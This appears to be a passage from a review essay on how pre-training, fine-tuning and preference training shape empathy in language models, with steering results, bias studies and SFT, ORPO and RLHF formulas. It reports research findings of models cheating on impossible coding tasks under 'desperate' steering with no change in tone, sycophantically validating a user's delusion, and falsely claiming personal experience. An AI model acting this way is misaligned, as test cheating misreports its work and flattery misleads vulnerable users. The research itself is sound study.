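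The "loving" vector was active before the replies to all 12 messages, which Sofroniew and colleagues see as consistent with a tendency to reply empathetically. They also tested eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one that would suit a reply, including one from a user who had lost their job after fifteen years and one from a user who was ignoring chest pains. In every case, "loving" was more active at the colon than at the end of the user's message. The emotions at the colon also correlated more strongly with those in the reply (0.87) than the emotions at the end of the message did (0.59). So the model does not simply carry the user's emotion over into its reply.

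However, one of the eight users was complaining about a boring sales report, and another had just learned that honey never spoils. If "loving" also rises before replies to these messages, that suggests general warmth more than a response to distress. Vectors that distinguish between messages, such as "sad" and "terrified", are better evidence that the model recognises distress. Empathetic behaviour needs warmth as well as this recognition, and the model seems to have both.

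The model also represents the emotions of the two speakers separately. In dialogues where the two speakers had different emotions, the researchers found one set of directions for whoever was speaking and another for the other person. These directions were much the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". If post-training had created this ability for the assistant alone, it probably wouldn't apply so readily to any pair of speakers. The researchers think the model inherited the ability from pre-training, where it had to predict dialogue between all kinds of people.

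### Steering towards and away from "loving"

Being able to read an emotion from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested this in two small Qwen models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* A simple classifier could tell positive tweets from negative ones with about 89% and 91% accuracy, using only activity along eight emotion directions. But when the researchers removed those directions, the models' own accuracy fell by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than when they made changes of the same size by removing random directions. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither statistically significant. The models may have stored the same information elsewhere.

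Sofroniew and colleagues tested for a causal effect by steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector from the model's activations as it writes. In a test of sycophancy, adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vectors made replies more sycophantic, while subtracting them made replies less sycophantic but harsher. Adding the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" vectors also made replies harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

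One user in the test believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory as explanations, and proposed a way to test the belief. Adding "loving" at a strength of 0.1 (a tenth of the typical size of the activations) made it call the paintings a "profound gift" and suggest painting "the sunrise after storms". With "loving" subtracted at the same strength, it rejected the belief more bluntly than it had without steering. Subtracting "calm" made the model swear at the user, tell them they were having a breakdown and demand in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist.

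Like the warm but false reply about coughing, the steered "loving" reply comforts the user by confirming what they fear. But the experiment does not show that empathy causes sycophancy, because affection for a neighbour's dog differs from understanding a frightened person, and the study has separate vectors for "empathetic" and "compassionate". Steering is also artificial, so its effects may be larger than those of the changes that occur in normal use.

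The vectors also affect other behaviour. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, increasing the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated without showing desperation in its text. An emotion vector can therefore change a model's behaviour without changing its tone, and ratings of tone would not detect this.

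### Before and after post-training

These tests all used the finished model. To find out what post-training had changed, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the base and finished models the same prompts and measured the vectors at the colon before each reply. Some prompts were neutral and others were emotionally charged or challenging, such as a message from a user who had withdrawn from their family to talk to the AI.

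Across the 171 emotions, activity in the two models had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. A linear relationship between the two models' emotion profiles therefore accounts for about 69% of the variation on neutral prompts and 45% on challenging ones. The profiles are clearly related, but less alike on the prompts that matter most for empathy. The 171 words include many near-synonyms, such as "scared", "frightened" and "afraid", so they are not 171 independent points of agreement.

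Post-training changed the activity of the emotion vectors in much the same way on both kinds of prompt (the changes had a correlation of 0.90). Subdued emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "sad" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less active. The table gives the average activity of a few of the vectors across all the prompts.

| Vector | Base model | Finished model | Change |
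|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.0348 | 0.0495 | +0.0147 |
| Sympathetic | 0.0322 | 0.0426 | +0.0104 |
| Compassionate | 0.0298 | 0.0393 | +0.0095 |
| Loving | 0.0276 | 0.0333 | +0.0057 |
| Sad | −0.0019 | 0.0246 | +0.0264 |
| Brooding | −0.0136 | 0.0267 | +0.0403 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.0058 | −0.0214 | −0.0272 |
| Playful | −0.0024 | −0.0304 | −0.0279 |

The "empathetic" vector had the highest average of all 171 vectors both before and after post-training, and "sympathetic" was second both times. This is the study's most direct evidence that something related to empathy was present in the base model and that post-training strengthened it. Post-training changed mood much more, making it quieter and sadder.

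Model activity unrelated to emotion can raise or lower these scores, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the concept is absent. The scores also don't measure how good a reply is. For both reasons, the ratio of 0.0348 to 0.0495 doesn't show that pre-training supplies 70% of the model's empathy.

The two models' replies were fairly similar. The user who had withdrawn from their family asked the model not to tell them to spend less time talking to it. The base model said it was "honored by your trust" but concerned about their isolation, and that it couldn't replace human relationships. The finished model was more direct and called the isolation a warning sign. Both replies identified the problem and responded to it, but a few examples chosen by the researchers are much weaker evidence than blind ratings of many replies.

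### Do the vectors keep their meaning?

Sofroniew and colleagues took the vectors from the finished model and used them to measure the base model too. They acknowledge that they assumed the vectors keep their meaning and did not measure how the directions might have changed. If post-training rotated the direction for "empathetic", the vector would fit the base model badly and might give it too low a score. Some of the apparent increase would then come from the method of measurement.

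The correlations offer some support, because vectors that had lost their meaning would be unlikely to produce such similar profiles. Another experiment offers stronger support. The researchers had each model choose between pairs of activities, such as comforting someone who is struggling or formatting data into tables, and scored each activity by how often the model chose it. They then steered the models with various emotion vectors. In the finished model, the more strongly a vector was associated with preferred activities, the more adding it tended to make activities attractive, with a correlation of 0.85. When they used the same vectors in the base model, the correlation was 0.87. So vectors from the finished model had the expected effects in the base model too, at least on these choices. Comforting someone who is struggling was also near the top of both models' preferences.

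Hollowell extracted new emotion vectors from a base model, Google's Gemma 2 27B. He followed the original method as closely as he could, using the same 171 words and 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both models, the emotion vectors differed most along a line running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, a dimension psychologists call valence. This line accounted for 26.7% of the variation between vectors in Gemma and about 26% in Claude. Its correlation with human ratings of valence was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude.

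The results for arousal, or how intense an emotion is, were less certain. The correlation with human ratings was 0.67, almost the same as Claude's 0.66, but the pattern appeared only with the full set of emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for two other open models. Correlations for valence reached 0.76 and 0.83, while the correlation for arousal reached 0.45 with stories written by one model and stayed below 0.21 with stories written by the other. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the effect of post-training as a shift towards lower valence and lower arousal, and the claim about arousal needs more caution than the one about valence.

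Hollowell argues that his results support the assumption in the Anthropic study. I would put it more narrowly. Two maps can show the same towns in the same arrangement even if one is upside down.

Hollowell found that Gemma, a base model, arranges emotions much as Claude does. The comparison can't show whether post-training changes the directions of the emotion vectors, because the two models come from different companies and learned from different data. The arrangement is also fairly easy to obtain, since Gemma's scores for individual tokens, before the model had processed any context, already correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of valence. A better test would extract vectors separately from the base and post-trained versions of one model and compare their directions, which Hollowell leaves to future work.

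Such a test would need to give both versions the same stories. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, a methodological comparison from 2026, points out that base models can't reliably follow an instruction to write a sad story. If each version wrote its own stories, the base model could seem to lack a representation of sadness when it had only failed to follow the instruction.

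### A base model that already answers as an assistant

Even if the vectors keep their meaning, the base model in the Anthropic study is not a clean example of learning from human text. When the researchers asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly withdrawing it, the model replied that it was "an AI assistant created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest". Nobody would have written that before chatbots existed, so the pre-training data most likely included text by or about AI assistants, perhaps including earlier versions of Claude.

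The base model may have learned to give caring replies from letters and forum posts, or from examples of how AI assistants typically console people. Both sources would be part of pre-training, so either is consistent with the first claim of the layered account. But only learning from letters and forum posts would support the stronger idea that empathy in chatbots comes from human writing.

Comparing versions of a model saved at different points in pre-training can also show when emotional abilities appear. She, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with an open model called Crystal in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* They gave each version the same small amount of training on dialogues so that it could follow instructions, then tried to steer it towards six emotions. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pre-training,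 when the effect began to rise sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and gave weaker results.

Every version received the same dialogue training, so the differences between them must come mostly from pre-training. Prompting could also make the model express anger before steering could, so a failed attempt at steering doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. The experiment tested whether the model could produce emotional text, but a model that can write an angry message may still be poor at answering one.

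Pre-training does not fully determine how a model expresses emotion. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied how often models express distress of their own, such as despair at failing to solve a puzzle. Base models tend not to behave like chatbots, so the researchers gave base and finished models the same partly written replies and scored the continuations. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed broadly similar amounts of frustration, but post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the partial replies were still neutral, 6% of the finished Gemma model's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo models.

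Expressing frustration is different from responding to someone else's, but the result is still a reason not to generalise from Claude. Anthropic's post-training shifted Claude towards subdued emotions, and another developer's post-training could shift a similar base model towards more intense ones.

### Empathy in an uncensored model

In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) tested whether a model without safety training represents empathy less clearly, as it should if empathy came from that training. The study used three small models: Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, an "uncensored" model whose developers had trained it to drop its safety restrictions. Cadile defines empathy as a willingness to set aside a task to help someone, even if the task suffers. In one scenario, a model that is supposed to be collecting coins comes across someone being harassed.

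Claude and GPT-4 wrote 50 pairs of texts about five such scenarios, with one text in each pair prioritising human wellbeing and the other efficiency. Cadile used 35 pairs to find an empathy direction in each model and the other 15 to test it. The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen empathetic text would score higher than a randomly chosen unempathetic one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At their best layers, Phi-3 and Qwen scored 1.00 and Dolphin scored 0.996.

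Cadile concludes that models encode empathy independently of safety training. Dolphin's high score suggests that safety training isn't necessary. But Dolphin had other training after pre-training, including training to follow instructions, and removing refusals doesn't undo that. The direction could therefore come from either pre-training or this other training.

The test was also easy to do well on by chance. With only 30 texts, about one in twenty random directions scored above 0.857. In Cadile's check against behaviour, all the texts had negative scores, though the empathetic ones were less negative. Cadile suggests that the direction may measure "absence of task focus" rather than empathy.

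A more serious problem appeared when Cadile used the three directions to score the same 12 texts by Phi-3. Phi-3's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of empathy, but Qwen's had almost none (−0.06) and Dolphin's had little (0.18). Cadile attributes this to each model storing the concept in its own coordinates. That would explain why a direction from one model doesn't work in another, but here each model used its own direction. If all three directions had captured empathy, they should have given similar rankings. With 12 texts, the disagreement could partly be chance, but it makes the near-perfect scores on the first test less impressive.

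Before any steering, Qwen's responses were more empathetic overall than those of Dolphin or Phi-3, although all three models did relatively well in a scenario about suicide. So even if the three models represent empathy equally clearly, they differ in how often they respond empathetically.

### Unequal empathy across social groups

Human writing contains prejudice as well as sympathy. Psychologists have found that people tend to empathise less with members of other social groups, and a model that learns to predict what people write could learn the same tendency.

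Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, looked for this pattern in four models using 6,050 short accounts of real experiences, such as feeling sad after dozens of job rejections. They told each model to take on an identity, for example with "You are a white person", and gave the person in the account either the same identity or a different one. The model then predicted how strongly that person had felt the emotion, from 0 to 100.

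For each combination of identities, the researchers averaged the predictions over all the accounts. They then standardised these averages, so that the unit is one standard deviation across combinations, and calculated a gap:

$$\delta = \text{average for the same group} - \text{average for different groups}$$

A positive gap means that the model predicted stronger feelings when the two identities matched.

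| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

Ten of the twelve gaps were larger than chance would readily produce, the exceptions being the religion gaps for Mistral and the larger Llama model. But these figures don't show how big the differences were on the original scale. If a model's averages were all within a point or two of each other, a tiny difference could still produce a large standardised gap.

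The wording of the prompt also mattered. With a more forceful instruction to adopt the identity, the larger Llama model's religion gap became −1.20, meaning it predicted stronger feelings for people of other religions. Because the researchers asked each model to take on an identity, a gap might partly reflect the model's prediction of how such a person would judge others. It doesn't directly show how the model would treat a user.

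Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, came closer to that situation by describing the user instead. They combined ages, genders and cultures into 315 user profiles and gave four models 300 accounts of emotional experiences. The models had to identify the emotion and write a reply. An automatic system scored the replies for emotional reaction, interpretation of the user's situation and exploration of feelings the user hadn't mentioned.

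All four models scored lowest with users from cultures labelled Confucian in the study. Combining attributes often weakened their effects. In Llama-3-70B, for example, describing a user only as 55 or older lowered the exploration score by 0.667 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the average effect was 0.003 when the profile could also include gender and culture. A lower score doesn't always mean a worse reply, since people from different cultures may want different kinds of support. The models named the emotion correctly only 12% to 18% of the time, so the results on recognition are less informative than those on replies.

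Pre-training is a plausible source of these differences, but neither study can confirm it. Hou and colleagues tested only models that had already been trained to follow instructions, and Malik and colleagues tested finished chatbots. Later training on example replies or human ratings could have introduced the differences or changed existing ones. The two Llama models in the first study also had very different gaps despite belonging to the same family, so exposure to biased text can't be the whole explanation.

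Researchers could trace the source by giving the base and finished versions of one model the same message from a distressed user, changing only the user's identity. They could supply the opening words of a reply, as Soligo and colleagues did. If the base model's replies differed by identity, that would point to pre-training, while a difference that appeared only in the finished model would point to the later stages.

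## Fine-tuning on example replies

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example replies, has had very different effects on empathy. In one 2025 study, small models trained this way beat their untuned versions in up to 99% of comparisons, while in another, SFT made a model less empathetic.

### What a model can learn from an example

Suppose a training example pairs the message about coughing with the warm, correct reply that begins "I'm so sorry about your dad." If the model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, that word adds about 3.0 to the loss. After "I'm so", even an untuned model might give "sorry" a probability of 0.9, which adds only about 0.1. Much of the loss therefore comes from a few early word choices that set the tone, which helps to explain why SFT can change a model's style with few examples.

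The same reply later describes the user as "looking for something you could have done". This shows more understanding than the opening, but it applies to few other users. Because the opening suits almost any sad message, it will probably recur throughout the training set, so SFT should teach a sympathetic opening more easily than the skill of noticing what is troubling someone.

An example reply doesn't include the reason its writer chose it. For example, a reply might gently tell a bereaved person who blames themselves that they couldn't have prevented the death. That reply fits the rule "correct false beliefs gently", but it fits "tell bereaved people that nothing they did made a difference" equally well. The second rule would give a false answer to someone who waited an hour before calling an ambulance. The model can learn which rule to follow only from other examples, in which the two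 rules lead to different replies.

Fine-tuning can bring a model's average rating close to people's without making the model better at predicting which ratings will be high or low. Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr (2025), in *Talk, Listen, Connect*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's ratings of how much empathy they felt for the tellers of 80 personal stories. On a five-point scale, people's ratings averaged 3.2 and the untuned model's 3.6. After training that included details about each reader, such as their gender and whether they had been through something similar, the averages were almost equal, but the correlation between the model's ratings and people's fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22.

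When the prompt stated how similar the reader's experience was to the storyteller's, the correlation was about 0.35 both before and after training. The model was rating stories, not writing replies, so the result may not carry over to conversation.

### Changing a small part of the model

Researchers often do this training without changing the model's original weights. The three studies of replies below all used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small addition to the weights instead. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

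$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is called the "rank". Their product has the same shape as $W$, but a small $r$ limits the changes the product can make. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

If such a small change makes a model's replies much more empathetic, that supports the first claim of the layered account. However, adapters for a whole model still take up megabytes, far more than a prompt.

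### From human examples to model-written ones

People wrote the conversations in the early training sets. Crowdworkers created EmpatheticDialogues, which Rashkin and colleagues released in 2018, by describing situations linked to 32 emotions and talking about them with a partner. It contains about 25,000 short conversations. ESConv, from 2021, has far fewer but longer conversations, and it labels the supporter's turns with strategies such as asking a question or offering reassurance. Good human dialogues are expensive to collect, so many researchers now have a large model write the replies.

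*Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* used both sources. It started with 2,000 situations from EmpatheticDialogues. Other researchers had already collected replies to these situations from people and from four models, along with human scores for each reply: 1 (bad), 2 (okay) or 3 (good). If a person's reply and a model's reply both scored 3, both became examples for SFT. If the person's reply scored 1 or 2 and the model's scored 3, they became a pair for preference training, with the model's reply preferred.

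In one situation, a takeaway bag ripped and someone's tacos fell on the ground. The human reply began "NOT THE TACOS!!!!" and scored 1, while GPT-4's "I'm really sorry to hear about your tacos" scored 3. Training on this pair would push a model towards the apology and away from the joke. In every such pair, the preferred reply comes from a model and the other from a person, so the training may teach a small model to sound like a chatbot as well as to be more empathetic. A reply from another model, Mixtral, also scored 3, although it included the claim "I've been there too". A model trained on this reply could learn to make the same false claim.

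### A large model as teacher

The researchers also had GPT-4o improve existing replies, written by people or by a model, and used the results to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In a basic prompt, they asked for more empathetic versions that kept the original meaning and averaged 28 words. In more targeted prompts, they added definitions of cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy and told GPT-4o to improve one of these, all three at once, all three in turn, or whichever was weakest.

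Each small model went through SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. A judge model compared each trained model's replies with those of its untuned version. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge rated the trained model's replies as more empathetic. The table gives win rates for models trained on improved versions of model-written replies. In the table, "targeted prompt" means the one that covered all three kinds of empathy at once.

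| Small model | Judge | Basic prompt, SFT | Basic prompt, SFT and DPO | Targeted prompt, SFT | Targeted prompt, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-4o | 62.4% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.6% | 96.8% | 94.8% | 99.2% |
| Mistral | GPT-4o | 89.2% | 93.2% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Mistral | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the targeted prompt raised Llama's win rate by 13.6 points with SFT alone and by 19.2 points with both kinds of training. Gemini's win rates were so high for every version that they left little room to show a benefit from better prompts. The choice of judge made an even bigger difference when the researchers trained Llama by SFT on human replies that GPT-4o had improved with the basic prompt. The win rate was 90.0% with Gemini as the judge but 56.4% with GPT-4o, not far above the 50% expected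 if training had done nothing.

More instructions did not always help. Three rewrites, each aimed at one of the three kinds of empathy, gave Llama a final win rate of 70.8% with GPT-4o as judge, slightly below the 73.6% it achieved with the basic prompt.

With the same judge, DPO raised Llama's win rate for all seven prompts and both sources of replies, by an average of 7.9 points. This doesn't prove that DPO is a better method than SFT, because the second stage also added data and training. The SFT examples also included both the original and the improved version of each model-written reply without marking which was better, while the preference pairs supplied that information.

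A win rate of 100% means that the judge always preferred the trained model, but the difference could still be small. The names "Llama-3.1-8B" and "Mistral-7B-v0.3" normally refer to base models, since the instruction-tuned versions have "Instruct" in their names. If the researchers started from base models, some of the gain probably came from learning to answer the user at all. People had scored the original replies, but only other models judged the trained models' replies, and a 2026 poster for *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* still reports no human ratings of them.

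### How a prompt becomes part of the weights

This kind of training transfers the effect of a prompt from one model to the weights of another. Let $x$ be a user's message, $p$ the targeted prompt and $y$ the teacher's reply. Leaving aside the draft that the teacher improves, SFT looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,p)}\left[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

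The teacher's reply depends on the prompt $p$, but the small model receives only $x$. The loss is lowest when the small model matches the teacher's replies without being given the prompt. The small model therefore learns to attend to all three kinds of empathy by default, as the prompt instructed the teacher to do, and deleting the system prompt would not remove this behaviour.

This also helps to explain why the small models beat GPT-4o after fine-tuning. With Gemini as judge, GPT-4o had beaten both of them in more than 96% of comparisons before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the best version of Llama beat GPT-4o in 80.4% of comparisons, and the best version of Mistral did so in 88.0%. All three models were given only a simple request for an empathetic reply. But the small models had learned from replies that GPT-4o wrote with targeted instructions and a draft to improve. GPT-4o had neither in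 the test, so a fairer test would give it both.

In the layered account, fine-tuning sets a default and prompts then adjust it, but here a prompt also shaped the default. Testing the trained Llama without a system prompt would show that its weights produce the empathetic style. However, the definition of empathy behind that style came from a prompt, and GPT-4o's ability to act on that definition came from its own training. A model's behaviour therefore does not always originate in the stage that last changed its weights.

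### Brief replies to people with trauma

Human ratings are less encouraging. In *The Pursuit of Empathy*, BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models to support people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They created 500 fictional people with varied experiences of trauma and 20 short exchanges for each, then used 6,000 of these 10,000 exchanges for training. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the supportive replies, and a clinical psychologist helped to design the prompts and check the dialogues.

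They then showed 116 people six messages and asked them to rate each model's replies for empathy from 1 to 5. For each model and message, they recorded whether the trained or untuned version had the higher average rating.

| Message | Models that did better untuned | Models that did better after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| A panic attack at the grocery store | 5 | 3 |
| Anger at a woman for leaving the user alone | 4 | 4 |
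| Depression that makes it hard to get out of bed | 3 | 5 |
| Feeling as if past abuse is happening again | 7 | 1 |
| Fear of the noise from a party | 3 | 5 |
| Thoughts of drinking to feel numb | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 26 | 22 |

A split of 26 to 22 could easily be due to chance, so the ratings are not evidence that SFT helped overall. BN and colleagues nevertheless state that fine-tuning improved perceived empathy. They also report larger gains on messages that clearly express distress and give the panic attack message as an example, but most models did better on that message without fine-tuning. SFT did worst on the message about abuse, perhaps the most distressing of the six.

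The training made all eight models' replies slightly more similar to Claude's, by 0.01 to 0.02 on a common measure that scores identical texts as 1. The training may have been too light to make much difference, or the small models may have copied Claude's phrases without its judgement. BN and colleagues found versions of "Have you considered joining a support group" more than ten times, and suggest that the smallest models learned an overly affirming style. Claude's replies won 72 of 96 comparisons with those of the small models.

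The message about anger shows another limit of imitation. Claude's reply recommends a support group for widowers, although the message doesn't say that the woman has died. Claude's instructions included the fictional person's background. A small model that sees only the message can't work out when "widowers" is the right word and can only learn how often such words appear in similar examples. One of the small models' replies asks whether the user has talked to her about how they feel, which would be reasonable advice after a separation but is painful to read if she has died.

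Some replies had more basic faults. One of the Qwen models told the user who could barely get out of bed, "amazing initiative! Exercise can definitely help with depression." Many other replies stopped mid-sentence. Raters may have marked these down for poor writing as much as for a lack of empathy.

The larger models seemed to improve most on the messages about depression, the party and drinking, while the smallest ones seemed to improve most on simpler messages, but six messages are too few to establish a pattern. The raters were members of the public, not patients, so the results don't show what would help people with PTSD.

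BN and colleagues also compared groups of raters. People over 60 gave Llama-3.2-3B an average of 3.66, and younger people gave it 3.51. People with graduate degrees rated two of the Qwen models lower than others did. Men and women gave similar ratings. The researchers report that the age and education differences remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. But the age difference is only 0.16 standard deviations, which would be far from significant with 116 people. The reported statistics are possible only if the researchers counted each rating as a separate observation, even though one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. The oldest rater was 64, so few can have been over 60. The comparisons also measure how much people liked a model, not how much they thought training had improved it.

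### When imitation made a therapist less empathetic

Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, compared SFT with a form of preference training as ways to teach a language model to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people change how they relate to painful thoughts instead of trying to eliminate them. Mistral-Large wrote both sides of 100 therapy sessions, another model checked them, and Tahir kept the best 50, which contained 1,250 therapist replies.

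Tahir used them to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. Some versions were also trained to write out their reasoning before each reply. Every version then held 150 sessions of 25 turns with patients played by GPT-5-mini. A Mistral-Large model fine-tuned on human evaluations scored the sessions on the nine items of the Therapist Empathy Scale, where higher scores mean more empathy.

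| Version of the model | Empathy without reasoning | Empathy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 5.45 | 5.29 |
| After SFT | 4.72 | 5.07 |
| After ORPO | 5.76 | 5.68 |

Without reasoning, SFT lowered the empathy score by 0.73 points, while ORPO, a form of preference training, raised it by 0.31. Scores for how well the models followed the therapy showed the same order. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.87 on three of the main subscales, so the judge may not have distinguished empathy from good technique.

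No person received or rated this therapy, so the scores depend heavily on the judge. A judge based on Mistral-Large might favour models that imitate Mistral-Large, yet SFT still scored worst. This makes a real decline more likely, although the same bias could have exaggerated ORPO's gain.

### How ORPO works

Odds ratio preference optimisation combines imitation and comparison in one step. Each example contains a message $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$. The loss, as given in *ORPO* (2024), is the average over all examples of

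$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{OR}},\qquad L_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is the usual SFT loss on the preferred reply. The second term falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The odds of a reply are $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is a typical probability per token, so that long replies don't automatically have tiny odds. The function $\sigma$ turns the logarithm of a ratio $R$ into $R/(1+R)$.

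Suppose $P$ is 0.6 for the warm, correct reply to the grieving user and 0.5 for the cold one. The odds are 1.5 and 1, so $L_{\mathrm{OR}}$ is $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51. Suppose training then raises the warm reply's $P$ to 0.7. If the cold reply's $P$ stays at 0.5, $L_{\mathrm{OR}}$ falls to 0.36. If it also rises, to 0.6, $L_{\mathrm{OR}}$ only falls to 0.50.

The SFT loss would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on the cold reply. The two replies share many words and the same medical facts, so training on one can easily make the other more likely too. ORPO penalises this, which puts more weight on the differences between the replies.

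### Why imitation alone may have done worse

Tahir argues that SFT taught the model the content of the example sessions, while ORPO taught it the process of therapy, such as when to reflect a patient's words back to them. With only 1,250 examples, the SFT model may also have learned details that didn't apply to new patients. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

The results for reasoning offer some support. Writing out its reasoning raised the SFT model's empathy score by 0.35 points but made no significant difference to the other models' scores. The examples with reasoning gave the model some of the therapist's reasons, which ordinary imitation of replies leaves out. When both models used reasoning, the SFT model still scored slightly below the untouched model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

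The model trained with ORPO also had more information to learn from, because ORPO needs a rejected reply for every example, so the comparison is between two sets of data as well as two methods. Tahir does not say where the rejected replies came from. If they were the model's own replies from before fine-tuning, for instance, ORPO would have directly discouraged the way it already replied. Pairs can also be based on expert judgement. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills* describes 36,000 pairs of counselling replies designed to match the preferences of professional psychotherapists.

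The length of the sessions could have further hurt SFT's performance. In training, every reply followed earlier turns written entirely by Mistral-Large. In the test, the model had to continue from its own earlier replies, and a different model played the patients. This mismatch between training and test data is called distribution shift. A clumsy reply in the third turn could lead to a situation that none of the examples covered, and such errors could build up over 25 turns. The other two studies tested single replies, so they would have missed this problem.

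The training a model has already had may matter most. Meta had already trained the untouched model to be a helpful assistant, and it scored 5.45 without any therapy examples. Further SFT can add to earlier training, but it can also overwrite it. Hong, Zhou and Feng similarly warn in *FreezeEmpath* that fine-tuning spoken chatbots on empathetic speech data may cause them to lose general abilities. The small models in the distillation study, by contrast, were probably base models with no assistant training to lose. If this explanation is right, the same 50 therapy sessions could make a base model more empathetic and its instruction-tuned version less so.

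## Training on human ratings and other rewards

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write a good reply, while preference training only requires someone to judge which reply is better. Most people can tell that one message of condolence is kinder than another, even if they would struggle to write either. But preference training rewards everything the raters liked about a reply, which may include agreeing with a user who is mistaken.

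### Turning comparisons into a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between two replies to the same message, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score replies in a way that explains their choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

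$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ for the message $x$, and $r$ is the reward. The function $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. If two replies have the same reward, the rater prefers each half the time. If one reply's reward is higher by 0.5, the rater prefers it 62% of the time, and if it is higher by 1, 73% of the time.

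For each comparison, the reward model's loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred reply scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

The reward is a single number that covers warmth, accuracy, length and everything else. If a rater chooses a kind but false reply, the comparison doesn't record whether they liked the kindness or the claim. The reward model can separate the two only if other comparisons do, for example by pairing two equally kind replies, one true and one false.

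### Deriving the ideal result

Developers then train the chatbot to write replies with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the new model's probability for each reply and $\pi_0$ is the starting model's. The starting model has usually had SFT already. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. The penalty keeps the model near the kinds of replies on which the reward model is accurate. It also helps stop the model from giving everyone the same high-scoring reply.

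The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form. For one message, the objective is a sum over all possible replies:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Call their total $Z$ and divide each one by it:

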